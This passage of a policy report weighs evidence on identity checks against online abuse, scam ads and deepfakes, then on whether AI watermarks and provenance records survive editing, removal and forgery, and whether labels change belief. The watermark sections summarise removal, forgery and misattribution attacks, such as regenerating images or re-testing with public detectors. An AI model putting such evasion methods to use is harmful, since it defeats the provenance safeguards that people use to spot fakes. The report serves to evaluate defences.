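That is a big assumption, because how much people swear on a political board depends on the news. The newspaper forum is another useful comparison, since its users were following the same summer's news. Swearing there barely changed, which puts the effect on the nickname site at about 1.5 points.

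The table's figure of 22.73% for slanderous posts after the law looks like a misprint for 27.73%. Cho and Kim counted 717 posts a month with swear words after the law. If these were 3.71% of the total, there were about 19,300 posts a month, and the 5,374 slanderous posts would be about 28% of them. Slander would then have fallen by about 3.5 points instead of 8.5, although it had risen by 4.3 points the year before.

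Over six months, the share of posts with swear words fell further, from 5.58% to 3.26%. But the number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, so a politician reading the board would have found more abuse there. South Korea elected a president that December, and people were writing more than twice as many posts as before the law.

It is also unclear how much easier the law made it to trace anyone. Cho and Kim note that most large sites already checked identities at sign-up and that existing members did not have to do anything new. Users may have reacted more to the publicity about the law than to the check. If so, a platform that introduced a check quietly might see a smaller effect.

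Cho and Kim point out that they studied only two sites and that people chose which one to use. Someone who wants to insult politicians may prefer a board with nicknames. A list of words also misses abuse that uses none of them.

### Did the same people become more polite?

We can't tell from the overall figures whether anyone changed their behaviour, because rude users may have left and polite ones joined. Cho and Kim therefore followed 199 people who had sworn on the nickname site in the month before the law. About 32% of them swore again in the month after it. For comparison, about 30% of the 378 people who had sworn there in July 2006 swore again within a month. By this measure, the law did not deter people who were already swearing.

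The two analyses also differ on who changed. In the overall figures, the share of posts with swear words fell from 2.11% to 1.03% among people who wrote more than 15 posts a month, and proportionally much less among people who wrote only one. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals, none of the swearers who had posted only once swore again, while the heaviest posters seemed more likely to do so than before.

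The result for heavy posters is weaker than it looks. The formula compares each group of 2007 users with the average for all 2006 users, instead of with people who posted equally often in 2006. Someone who writes 50 posts a month has many more chances to swear again than someone who writes one, so heavy posters would look worse even if the law had no effect.

The individual analysis also doesn't measure how often people swore. Someone who swore twenty times before the law and once after it counts as having sworn again. The share of abusive posts could therefore fall even if the same people kept swearing occasionally.

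### The regulator's smaller figure

According to Poynter (2012), South Korea's communications regulator found that the law reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, which probably means 0.9 percentage points. Cho and Kim found a 28% relative fall in swearing, equal to 1.45 percentage points, so the two findings are closer than they first appear.

The rest of the gap could come from what each counted. A person looking for malicious comments might include a politely worded lie that a list of swear words would miss, and might ignore a swear word aimed at nobody. The regulator may also have looked at different sites or a different period. A simple before-and-after comparison would also leave out the rise that Cho and Kim found in 2006, which accounts for a third of their 2.18 points.

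Even if the 2.18-point estimate is right, the law prevented little more than a third of the posts with swear words. That could make a forum noticeably more pleasant, but most of the abuse would remain.

### People who are abusive under a known name

A later South Korean study found more abuse on sites that checked identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign. The law requiring identity checks was about to end, and only five of the sites still enforced it. Insults or swear words appeared in 18.1% of comments on those five sites and 11.5% on the others.

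This doesn't show that the checks made people ruder, because the sites with checks attracted different crowds. People who wrote at least ten comments produced 48% of the comments on those sites, compared with 21% elsewhere. Cho and Kwon matched people who wrote similar amounts, and the difference in rudeness remained. But this matching can't correct for a site whose readers are angrier to begin with.

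Cho and Kwon also found that people who logged in through a social media account were less abusive. Insults or swear words appeared in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% of everyone else's. Other readers could click through to their profiles, so they may have cared more about what friends would think than about whether the police could find them. But they had chosen to log in this way, and someone planning to insult people might well choose not to.

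The Los Angeles Times had a similar experience, according to Poynter. Its blogs, where people commented through Facebook, needed much less moderation than its news stories, which allowed pseudonyms. Blogs and news stories may attract different readers, though.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on a German petition website. All commenters gave the site a real name and address, but about 29% hid their names from the public. Those who showed their names were more aggressive, though Rost and colleagues describe the effect as small and do not claim that showing a name caused the aggression. They suggest that these commenters believed they were punishing wrongdoing, and that a name made the criticism more credible.

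The petition site could have traced every commenter, so the study compares public real names with traceable pseudonyms. It can't show how people behave when nobody can trace them.

Twitter argued against identity checks after football fans racially abused England players over the Euro 2020 final. The Premier League had called for better verification in April 2021, according to Time. In *Combatting online racist abuse*, Twitter reported that 99% of the account owners it had permanently suspended over the tournament were "identifiable", and concluded that ID checks probably wouldn't have prevented the abuse.

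Twitter did not define "identifiable". A phone number or an email address might have been enough, which is very different from a checked passport. It gave no figure for its other users. If 99% of all accounts were identifiable in the same sense, the result would show only that abusers were as identifiable as everyone else. Twitter also had a commercial reason to resist a check that would make signing up harder.

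The finding does show that many people will post racist abuse from accounts that somebody could probably trace. They may have been too angry to think about being traced, or may have assumed nobody would bother.

### Taiwan's checks on advertisers

A 2023 Taiwanese law required social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Investment scams continued, and in 2024 the government extended the checks to all advertisers. Platforms must also draw up fraud prevention plans, publish regular transparency reports, and remove or restrict access to a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice, according to Taipei Times (2025). Missing that deadline can cost a platform up to NT$25 million, or about $780,000, as Taipei Times (2024) reported.

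Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and of advertisements that impersonate someone by 94%. But according to internal documents obtained by Reuters, tests by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore.

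Both sets of figures can be right, because the ministry's reflect everything Taiwan did. If people in Taiwan used to see 100 scam advertisements, verification would remove at most 29. Other measures would have to remove 67 of the remaining 71 to produce a 96% fall. The comparison is rough, because Meta measured an immediate effect on scams in general, while the ministry looked at particular kinds over a longer period. Still, it suggests that verification accounted for less than half of the fall.

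Taiwan had several other measures in place. Its financial regulator used AI tools to find scam advertisements and took down more than 107,000 of them in three years, according to Taiwan News. People can also report scams on a government website. By July 2026 they had filed more than a million reports, and the authorities had taken down more than 500,000 advertisements and messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*.

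Fines gave Meta a strong reason to cooperate. Regulators threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and its staff calculated that the total would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan. The threat seems to have mattered more than the fines Taiwan imposed, which in 2025 came to only about $590,000 for four violations.

Meta's 29% figure may also understate what verification can do over time. When a scanner finds a scam, a platform that knows who paid for it can close that person's other accounts and refuse to open new ones. A test of the immediate effect would miss most of this benefit. Without checks, banned advertisers can sign up again. A 2022 analysis obtained by Reuters found that seven in ten of Meta's new advertisers were promoting fraud, illegal goods or poor-quality products.

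Counts of advertisements can mislead too. In Japan, Meta worked out which terms regulators were typing into its public advertisement library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This removed real scams, but anyone using the library to measure the problem would then underestimate it. Reports from victims are harder to distort in this way. Reuters doesn't list Taiwan among the places where it says Meta used this tactic.

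Kocpc reports that Taiwanese police recorded 43% fewer cases of telephone and online fraud in July 2026 than in August 2024, and that financial losses were 71% lower. The comparison covers only two months and reflects every measure against fraud, so it can't show how much verification contributed.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many of the advertisements that Taiwan kept out ran in other countries. A scammer can buy one campaign that covers Taiwan, Brazil and India. If the scammer hasn't passed the identity check, Meta leaves out Taiwan, and its software shows the advertisement more often in the other two countries. If a $900 budget had been split evenly among the three, spending in Brazil and India would rise from $300 to $450 each. Taiwan would be safer, but Brazilians and Indians would see 50% more of these advertisements, and Meta would still earn $900.

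In March 2025, Meta's staff wrote that revenue from blocked advertisements was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that harm would move in the same way. The 29% fall covers only the markets that required verification, so it overstates the worldwide benefit.

Displacement of this kind is partly the platform's choice, because Meta could refuse to show an advertisement anywhere until the buyer had passed a check. Its staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams to other countries unless Meta enforced it globally. They also warned that regulators in the countries receiving those scams would probably crack down in turn, so one country's rule could eventually lead others to adopt it.

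Reuters later tried to run a suspicious investment advertisement in Britain and Australia. It ran in Britain without further scrutiny. In Australia, where Meta faces large fines and must verify financial advertisers, the company blocked it and asked for proof of authorisation.

Britain's financial regulator found 1,052 advertisements from unauthorised sellers of risky financial products on Meta's platforms in one week, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*. More than half came from advertisers the regulator had already reported to Meta. Knowing who an advertiser is doesn't help much if the platform keeps running their advertisements.

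Scammers can also move to another channel within the same country. *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (Yang, December 2025) reported a warning that scam groups in Taiwan were turning to private messages, posing as someone the victim knew. The police figures suggest that these messages haven't replaced everything the scammers lost. But checking advertisers doesn't protect someone who receives a private message in a clone of her brother's voice.

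### Pornhub's verified uploaders

In December 2020 Pornhub, a pornography site with a known problem of non-consensual videos, restricted uploads by identity. According to BBC News, it limited them to its content partners and performers in its "Model Programme", and said it would let others upload once it had a compulsory verification process. It also suspended videos from unverified uploaders, which cut its collection from about 13.5 million videos to 4.7 million (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

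Pornhub removed the 8.8 million videos because it hadn't verified the uploaders. They included lawful videos as well as abusive ones, so the number doesn't measure how much abuse the rule prevented. Some performers and their supporters complained that the change threatened performers' livelihoods.

Pornhub also banned most downloads and relied on fingerprint matching to stop people from reposting removed videos. If abuse fell afterwards, either measure could have been the reason. The FTC alleged that the site's owner, Aylo, had previously failed to ban people who uploaded child sexual abuse material or to stop them from uploading it again, so enforcing the old rules might by itself have helped a lot.

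There isn't a good measure of the result either. Pornhub removed 653,465 items that broke its rules in 2020, according to Engadget. A lower number in a later year could mean less abuse or less careful moderation. In *Pornhub data out of context tells us nothing*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, warns against reading much into such counts. Its analysts often can't act on a video because they can't prove that the person in it is a child.

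Checking an uploader's identity also doesn't show that everyone in a video agreed to appear. A man could pass the check with his own passport and then upload a deepfake of a former girlfriend. He would be easier to punish, which would deter some men, but the site would still have to check that she had consented.

### Arrests for sexual deepfakes in South Korea

South Korea offers some evidence on whether catching people deters sexual deepfakes, although the police there have relied on investigations since the real-name law ended. The country's media regulator received 1,913 deepfake sex videos for review in 2021 and 23,109 in 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The number fell to 15,808 in 2025, during a police crackdown on online sex crimes, then reached 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. At that rate,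 the 2026 total will be about 26,000, the highest yet.

*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that the police caught 3,557 people in the 2025 crackdown. Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases. The arrests may have helped reduce the number of videos that year, but if so, the effect was short-lived. The count includes only videos that somebody found and sent in, so better detection could also explain part of the later rise.

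Other figures are not very reassuring. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that the number of digital sex crime victims aged 19 or younger passed 3,000 in 2025 for the first time since a national support centre began keeping records in 2018. This total includes victims of crimes that didn't involve deepfakes.

Nearly half of the people caught in the 2025 crackdown were teenagers. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said that many young suspects saw the images as entertainment to share with friends and didn't realise that what they had done was a serious offence. A boy who thinks he is playing a joke has no reason to worry about being traced, so telling him that it is a crime might deter him more than checking his identity.

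The next crackdown ran from November 2025 to May 2026 and caught 1,506 people, of whom 47% were again teenagers, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). Police detained 87 of them.

Foreign platforms often slow investigators down. The police sent them 26,697 requests for data and received answers to 58%. An identity check could make those answers more useful, because the platform would have a name to hand over, but it would not help with the 42% of requests that went unanswered.

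In September 2026, police arrested a police officer in Seoul on suspicion of making more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew, according to Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. He allegedly made them over more than two years while serving on the force, and shared some on the messaging app Telegram.

Investigators took months to find the South Korean police officer accused of using AI to fake and share nude photos. He had already been investigated for a similar offence before he joined the police, and prosecutors had suspended that case, according to 李 (2026), in *韩国一警察涉嫌利用AI伪造他人裸照并传播被捕*. If the allegations are true, he did this knowing that the police could trace people, because they had traced him before.

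### Rented accounts, stolen names and forged documents

The easiest way around an identity check is to use an account that belongs to someone who has passed it. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried to place advertisements promising returns of 10% a week on Facebook and Instagram. He told three resellers that he intended to break Meta's rules, and each set up an advertising account for him within hours.

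Horwitz paid each reseller a signup fee of $30 or less, plus a share of his advertising spending. Two of the accounts came through large Chinese agencies that are official partners of Meta. His advertisements reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He gave the resellers his real name, but a fraudster probably would not have, and the resellers took payment in cryptocurrency.

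Horwitz couldn't choose Taiwan or Singapore in Meta's system, because both require verification. Checks can therefore limit what people do with a rented account, at least when the platform applies them to the advertiser as well as the agency. Elsewhere, a $30 fee would hardly deter the fraudster in the earlier example, who expected to make $1,000 from a fake celebrity video.

Renting or stealing a verified account gets round an identity check because the check usually establishes who opened the account, not who is using it today. A thief also gets the owner's friends and reputation. When investigators ask the platform for a name, they may find a student who rented out her login or someone whose password was stolen. This is worse than finding nobody if they assume the name must be right.

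Checking a document with the agency that issued it, as Thailand's draft would require for higher-risk advertisers, exposes a forged passport in an invented name. But if the forgery uses a real person's details, the agency will confirm them.

Some services therefore compare the document with a live video of the user's face. The Hong Kong syndicate that applied for loans with stolen identities used a face-swapping program to try to pass such checks. As these programs improve, platforms will need evidence that is harder to fake, such as an in-person visit or a cryptographic credential on the user's phone. Neither would stop the owner from lending out the account afterwards.

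Fraudsters can also try to buy a badge. Meta sells badges to businesses that pass an identity check and pay a monthly fee. The badge shows that Meta has authenticated the profile, but a customer might think Meta has also approved the investment on offer. A fraudster who registers a shell company or takes over an account with a badge can exploit this mistake. The A ratings on the fake Biden calls gave phone companies similar false confidence.

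Fraudsters in Taiwan still use these methods. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs described them frequently changing accounts and impersonating other people. It wants platforms to check high-risk accounts more thoroughly and to find other accounts connected to the ones they ban. Meta disabled more than 40,000 accounts for placing fraudulent advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, about two years after the law passed.

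Sanz (2026), in *Tech professionals warn of privacy risks in proposed ID rule*, reports that the Philippine Computer Professionals' Union says compulsory SIM registration did not solve the country's cybercrime problem. The union is campaigning against the government's ID plan, so its claim needs better evidence than continuing scams. Cybercrime might have grown even faster without the law.

Evading an identity check takes money and planning. An organised fraud group can spread the cost over thousands of victims, while a teenager who is angry with a classmate probably won't rent an account first. Identity checks therefore work best against people who plan the least, but they are also the least likely to think about being traced, so a lasting ban may matter more to them than fear of legal action.

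### How far does this carry over to deepfakes?

Scam advertisements that use a celebrity's cloned face or voice are close to what Taiwan and Meta studied. The advertiser needs a paid account, and the platform can check the buyer before anyone sees the advertisement. This check works much the same whether a model or an actor made the video. A country that introduces verification can therefore expect a useful fall in these scams, though verification alone will probably reduce them by much less than 96%, and some will move abroad.

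The findings on insults are a poorer guide to deepfakes. Someone can type a swear word in a second, while a deepfake requires at least a photograph, a tool and a decision to share the result. This gives the maker more time to worry about being traced, but also more time to find an account in somebody else's name. The forum studies can't show which of these matters more.

The benefit of a modest reduction is also less evenly spread for deepfakes than for swearing. If a forum has 28% fewer posts with swear words, everyone who reads it benefits a little. If 28% fewer people make fake nudes, some victims are spared entirely, but a girl whose classmate ignores the rule suffers as much as before. The reduction would still be worthwhile.

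Motives also differ. The petition commenters were willing to sign their insults because they thought they were in the right. People who share a fake video of a politician may feel the same way, especially if they believe it, but whoever made the video knows it is false and has more reason to hide.

Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague might be terrified that she will find out, so showing his real name publicly could deter him. But under South Korea's law, only the platform received the name, so the law's results can't show how strong this fear is. He could also send the picture in a private chat, which a check on public posts wouldn't cover.

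A better test would introduce identity checks for randomly chosen groups of users and compare how many victims report deepfakes from each group. It would also have to count reports from other platforms and private chats, because fewer reports on one platform might only mean that the abuse had moved.

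## Do marks survive, and do viewers see and heed them?

Suppose a commercial video model marks the fake clip of the mayor. The mark helps a voter only if it survives editing and uploading, nobody deliberately removes it, the platform turns it into a label, and the voter notices and understands the label. The mark must also be hard to forge. If anyone could put the same mark on a genuine recording, a mayor who really had confessed could pass the recording off as synthetic.

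### Accidental loss

The most favourable results for ordinary editing come from Google's own test. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs with a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, then applied 30 common edits, such as compression, rotation, filters and overlaid text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.62% for the best rival watermark. With every edit at its harshest setting, it still found 99.72% of SynthID's marks.

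The short message inside the watermark was more fragile. Under harsh combinations of edits, the detector found 98.06% of the marks but read only 89.46% of the bits correctly. The message has 136 bits, so if the errors were independent, the chance of reading all of them correctly would be 0.8946¹³⁶, or about one in four million. The test didn't use error-correcting bits, which would improve those odds. Still, a watermark can survive well enough to show that a file is synthetic but not well enough to identify the customer who made it.

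Google chose the edits and trained SynthID to withstand edits like them, so the test can't show what happens to a file on a less predictable route. Jia and colleagues propose measuring a mark's durability along the route that files actually take:

durability = probability that the detector finds the mark after the journey, given that it found the mark before

The same watermark can therefore be very durable in one setting and not in another. In July 2026 Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's image generator, Muse Image, and Meta's new detector recognised them all. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 55%, according to GDN Online, so the watermark's durability under heavy cropping was 45%. With so few pictures, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 40% and 70%.

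According to EBU Spotlight (2026), a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. But people often crop this heavily. Cropping a widescreen picture to fill an upright phone screen leaves only about 32% of it. EBU Spotlight also found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

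Signed metadata is much easier to lose. A reporter at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that just saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms (*Platform Transparency Falters*, 2025), and all of them stripped out the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it did so in the description, where few viewers would look. One video is a tiny sample, but a platform's software probably treats most similar uploads the same way.

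### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a watermark can choose the method that damages it most. In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues describe removal as one of three kinds of attack. Another is misattribution, which makes a file appear to come from the wrong source or makes a real file look synthetic. The third is denial of service, which means overloading a checking service so that nobody can use it, perhaps just before releasing a fake on the eve of an election.

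*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test of watermark removal, covers 32 image watermarks and 34 ways of altering a picture. It used 1,000 pictures from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blurring and small crops. No watermark survived every alteration, and many otherwise strong ones failed when the picture was tilted slightly.

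Regeneration did the most damage. In this attack, another AI model redraws the picture, and the new content largely replaces the hidden signal. Watermarks added to finished pictures were especially vulnerable, while some built into the generation process held up much better. Google chose to mark finished pictures so that SynthID could work with all its models, which may have made the watermark less robust. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration attacks, but the strongest attacks in the WARP tests use much more capable models.

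The detection rates in WARP may be inaccurate. Abud and colleagues calculated their false-positive rates by assuming that the bits in an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses, a shortcut Gowal and colleagues warn against. The comparison between kinds of attack is probably more reliable than any single rate.

Two other teams have attacked SynthID itself. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 model, done without access to Google's detection code. The watermark survived one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The researchers used Google's chatbot Gemini to check whether the watermark remained, and Gemini is not fully reliable at this. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) describes it mixing up its answers.

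The other attack, UnMarker, worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. The attackers didn't need to know where a picture came from.

An attack that removes a watermark only half the time can still be useful, because the attacker needs just one clean version of a fake. If he makes ten versions and attacks each one, the chance that all ten keep their watermark is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. He can then use a public detector to find a clean one. This calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which may not hold if all ten pictures look alike.

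The EU code of practice and California's law both call for public detectors. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from a detector's results, and they want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making a detector public. A company can also limit how many files each person may check, but this would slow down a newsroom with hundreds of pictures as well as an attacker.

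A company can improve its detector after an attack becomes known, but it can't change the marks on files that people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore put more weight on threats they can address when adding the mark. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to remove even the best invisible watermarks. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat signed metadata and fingerprints too.

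### Forged marks

Researchers have also copied watermarks onto pictures that never had them. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) needed only one marked picture and no access to the system that had marked it. They trained a model to judge whether a picture looks watermarked, without using any real watermarks, and used it to remove and forge marks. Most of the team work at Meta, which has its own watermarks to protect.

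*WMCopier* (2025) describes another forgery method, which needs a collection of marked pictures from a generator but no knowledge of how the generator marks them. That requirement would stop few attackers, because anyone who can use a generator can collect its pictures. The method's developers reported the problem to Amazon and worked with the company on possible defences.

One defence is to make the watermark depend on the picture. Google trains SynthID this way, so a pattern taken from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches the stored fingerprint of a picture the company's model made. A genuine photograph would usually have no match, but false matches become more common as the collection of fingerprints grows.

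*Reject and Report* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals when someone has forged it. One example in the paper is a mark forged onto a real photograph from an American military image library. The paper also warns that hiding a watermark from outsiders doesn't prevent forgery, because someone may be able to copy the signal without being able to tell which pictures contain it.

An attacker can also leave the watermark intact and give the file a misleading history. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 pictures, watermarked them as synthetic and attached valid C2PA records that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. They didn't need to break any cryptography, because the standard doesn't require the signer to disclose that a picture is AI-generated. A checker that read only the record would report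 a human edit, even though the watermark still identified the picture as synthetic.

Nemecek and colleagues then checked both signals together and sorted all 3,500 test files correctly. They know of no platform that does this. The test files had undergone only mild compression, cropping and resizing, so the result shows that the comparison works when the watermark is intact. The comparison would not catch someone who had removed the watermark first.

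### How a false mark discredits a real photograph

An official who wants to discredit a real photograph of soldiers beating a prisoner could have someone add a forged AI watermark and post the result. If a journalist ran that copy through the AI company's detector, it would test positive, and the official could cite the company's own tool as proof that the beating never happened. Researchers call the advantage liars gain from the existence of convincing fakes the "liar's dividend".

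People already dismiss real pictures as fakes without a detector's support. When a photograph of a charred body spread online at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, some observers called it an AI fake. Several experts thought it was probably real, but by then the doubts were widespread, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). If a company's official detector flagged a real picture as AI-made, that result would be even harder to rebut than a stranger's suspicion.

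The official may not need to forge anything. Young and colleagues describe someone who opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change to a patch of sky. The editor correctly records that it used AI, and a simple checker then reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit was made, along with a small copy of the original, so that they can see how little changed.

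A photographer whose camera signs its pictures can show that the official's copy was altered. Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so the copy no longer matches the camera's record, while the original still does. But many witnesses don't have such a camera, and people may see the official's copy long before anyone finds the original.

A camera's signature could also make a fake look real. In another of Young and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker strips the marks from an AI picture, adds a statement that a camera took it, and signs it with a certificate stolen from a device. A checker can reject the signature only if somebody has discovered the theft and updated the list of trusted signers. Until then, the fake may look more trustworthy than a real photograph with no record.

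### Why Microsoft would show the public fewer results

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a C2PA record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In these, either the file still has a valid record that matches it, or the record is missing but the watermark leads to a stored copy that matches. The 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, because most files today don't have a C2PA record.

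They recommend that public tools consider displaying only these high-confidence results. Investigators could have access to the weaker signals because they can weigh them against other evidence. This rule would protect the photograph of the soldiers, since a forged watermark would not lead to a matching record.

It would also hide many correct results. A screenshot of an AI picture has a different hash from the original, so even if the watermark survives and leads to the right record, the hashes will not match and the public will see no result. OpenAI's checker, by contrast, looks for a SynthID watermark as well as a C2PA record. This approach catches more synthetic pictures than Microsoft's but is more likely to discredit a real one.

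Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in a rule that depends on C2PA records. But its technical argument is sound. A watermark is supposed to survive changes, so it can't show that a file is unchanged. Young and colleagues would allow weaker results as long as viewers can clearly tell them apart from strong ones. That seems the better choice for a newspaper editor, who can read an explanation, but someone scrolling past hundreds of posts probably won't read one.

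### How often platforms label synthetic posts

A mark that survives doesn't help viewers if the platform ignores it. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

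A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains many of the remaining failures. Google and OpenAI put the AI disclosure in a C2PA record, while Meta puts it in an older kind of metadata that the IPTC maintains, and most of the platforms don't read both.

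| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform missed or did not read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Content from Meta, among others |
| TikTok | About one third | Content from Meta, among others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | C2PA records |

LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which would produce its 67% score if each company had supplied a third of the files. The chance of getting a label therefore depends on the generator, rather than being two in three for every AI picture. Someone who knows this can avoid a label by choosing the right generator, without removing anything. The IPTC recommends that generators add both kinds of metadata, which would fix much of the problem with little effort.

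These audits are an easy test for the platforms, because the auditor used well-known generators and didn't try to remove the marks. People who download, crop and repost a file will probably see fewer labels. But platforms may also use the marks in ways an outsider can't see. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that they sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it.

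Both audits took place before the EU and California rules began to apply in August 2026, so the platforms may have improved since, though California's duty for large platforms to show provenance data starts only in January 2027. Later in August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies that make AI generators and found none at seven of them. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

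### What a label does to belief

Labels make people doubt synthetic pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025. Six posts contained real news photographs and six AI-made or AI-altered images. Some participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images had a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". All participants then judged whether the pictured events had happened.

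The labels lowered belief in the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Many people still believed the labelled fakes. The participants were fairly young and well educated, with an average age of 31, and older users might respond differently.

Labelling a picture as AI-generated can also make people doubt a true claim that accompanies it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. The labels made the AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. A charity that illustrates an accurate famine report with a labelled AI picture may therefore lose readers' trust in its figures.

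Labels have weaker and less consistent effects on text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults considered an article less accurate if it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) describes an American experiment with more than 1,500 people. Most participants believed the labels on messages about public policy, yet the messages persuaded them just as much. This makes sense, because the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there.

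In an experiment with more than 400 people, an AI label made false social media posts about science seem more credible and true ones less credible, The Debrief reports. Perhaps some readers associate AI with objectivity. The experiment tested written claims about science, and its result conflicts with the larger studies of images, so it is weak evidence that a label on a deepfake video would have the same effect.

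The wording of the label matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that distinguishes labels about how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. The warnings did more to discourage sharing. A watermark supports only the first kind of label. It lets a detector establish that a model made a picture, but somebody has to read the post to decide whether it is misleading.

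### Unlabelled fakes gain credibility

When people see labels on some pictures, they tend to trust the rest a little more. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlabelled images gained about 0.054 standard deviations in credibility, about a fifth as much as labelled ones lost. The larger experiments on political posts also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic. This helps real photographs, but it also helps any fake that the platform misses.

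These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label before the labels do more good than harm. If it labels a share *p* of them, the average change in how authentic a fake seems is

−0.27*p* + 0.054(1 − *p*)

| Share of fakes labelled | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 67%, as on LinkedIn and Pinterest | −0.16 |
| 33%, as in the first audit | −0.05 |
| 14%, as on Instagram | +0.01 |

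The two effects cancel out when the platform labels one fake in six, or about 17%. Instagram's result in March 2026 was slightly below that, so by this estimate its labels did not make the average fake less believable. The estimate probably exaggerates the problem, because half of the AI images in the experiment had labels, and people who rarely see a label have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Even so, labeling only a few fakes may be no better than labeling none.

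The German research centre CISPA found that labels reduced belief in false claims made with AI images, but made people more likely to trust false content without a label, including real pictures with false captions. Someone who posts a photograph of an old flood as if it happened yesterday might therefore benefit when a platform labels AI images.

People can also believe that a picture is synthetic when it has no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed an image was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. The belief may not have caused the lower rating, because people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.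 Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where a picture came from, so labelling AI images may not be enough to restore trust in real ones.

### Does a mark have to stop experts?

Defenders of watermarks reply that they never promised the marks would stop everyone. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares watermarks to other security measures that are useful but imperfect. If they catch only 90% of cases, she says, "that's still a great leap from 0", according to Reuters' *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026).

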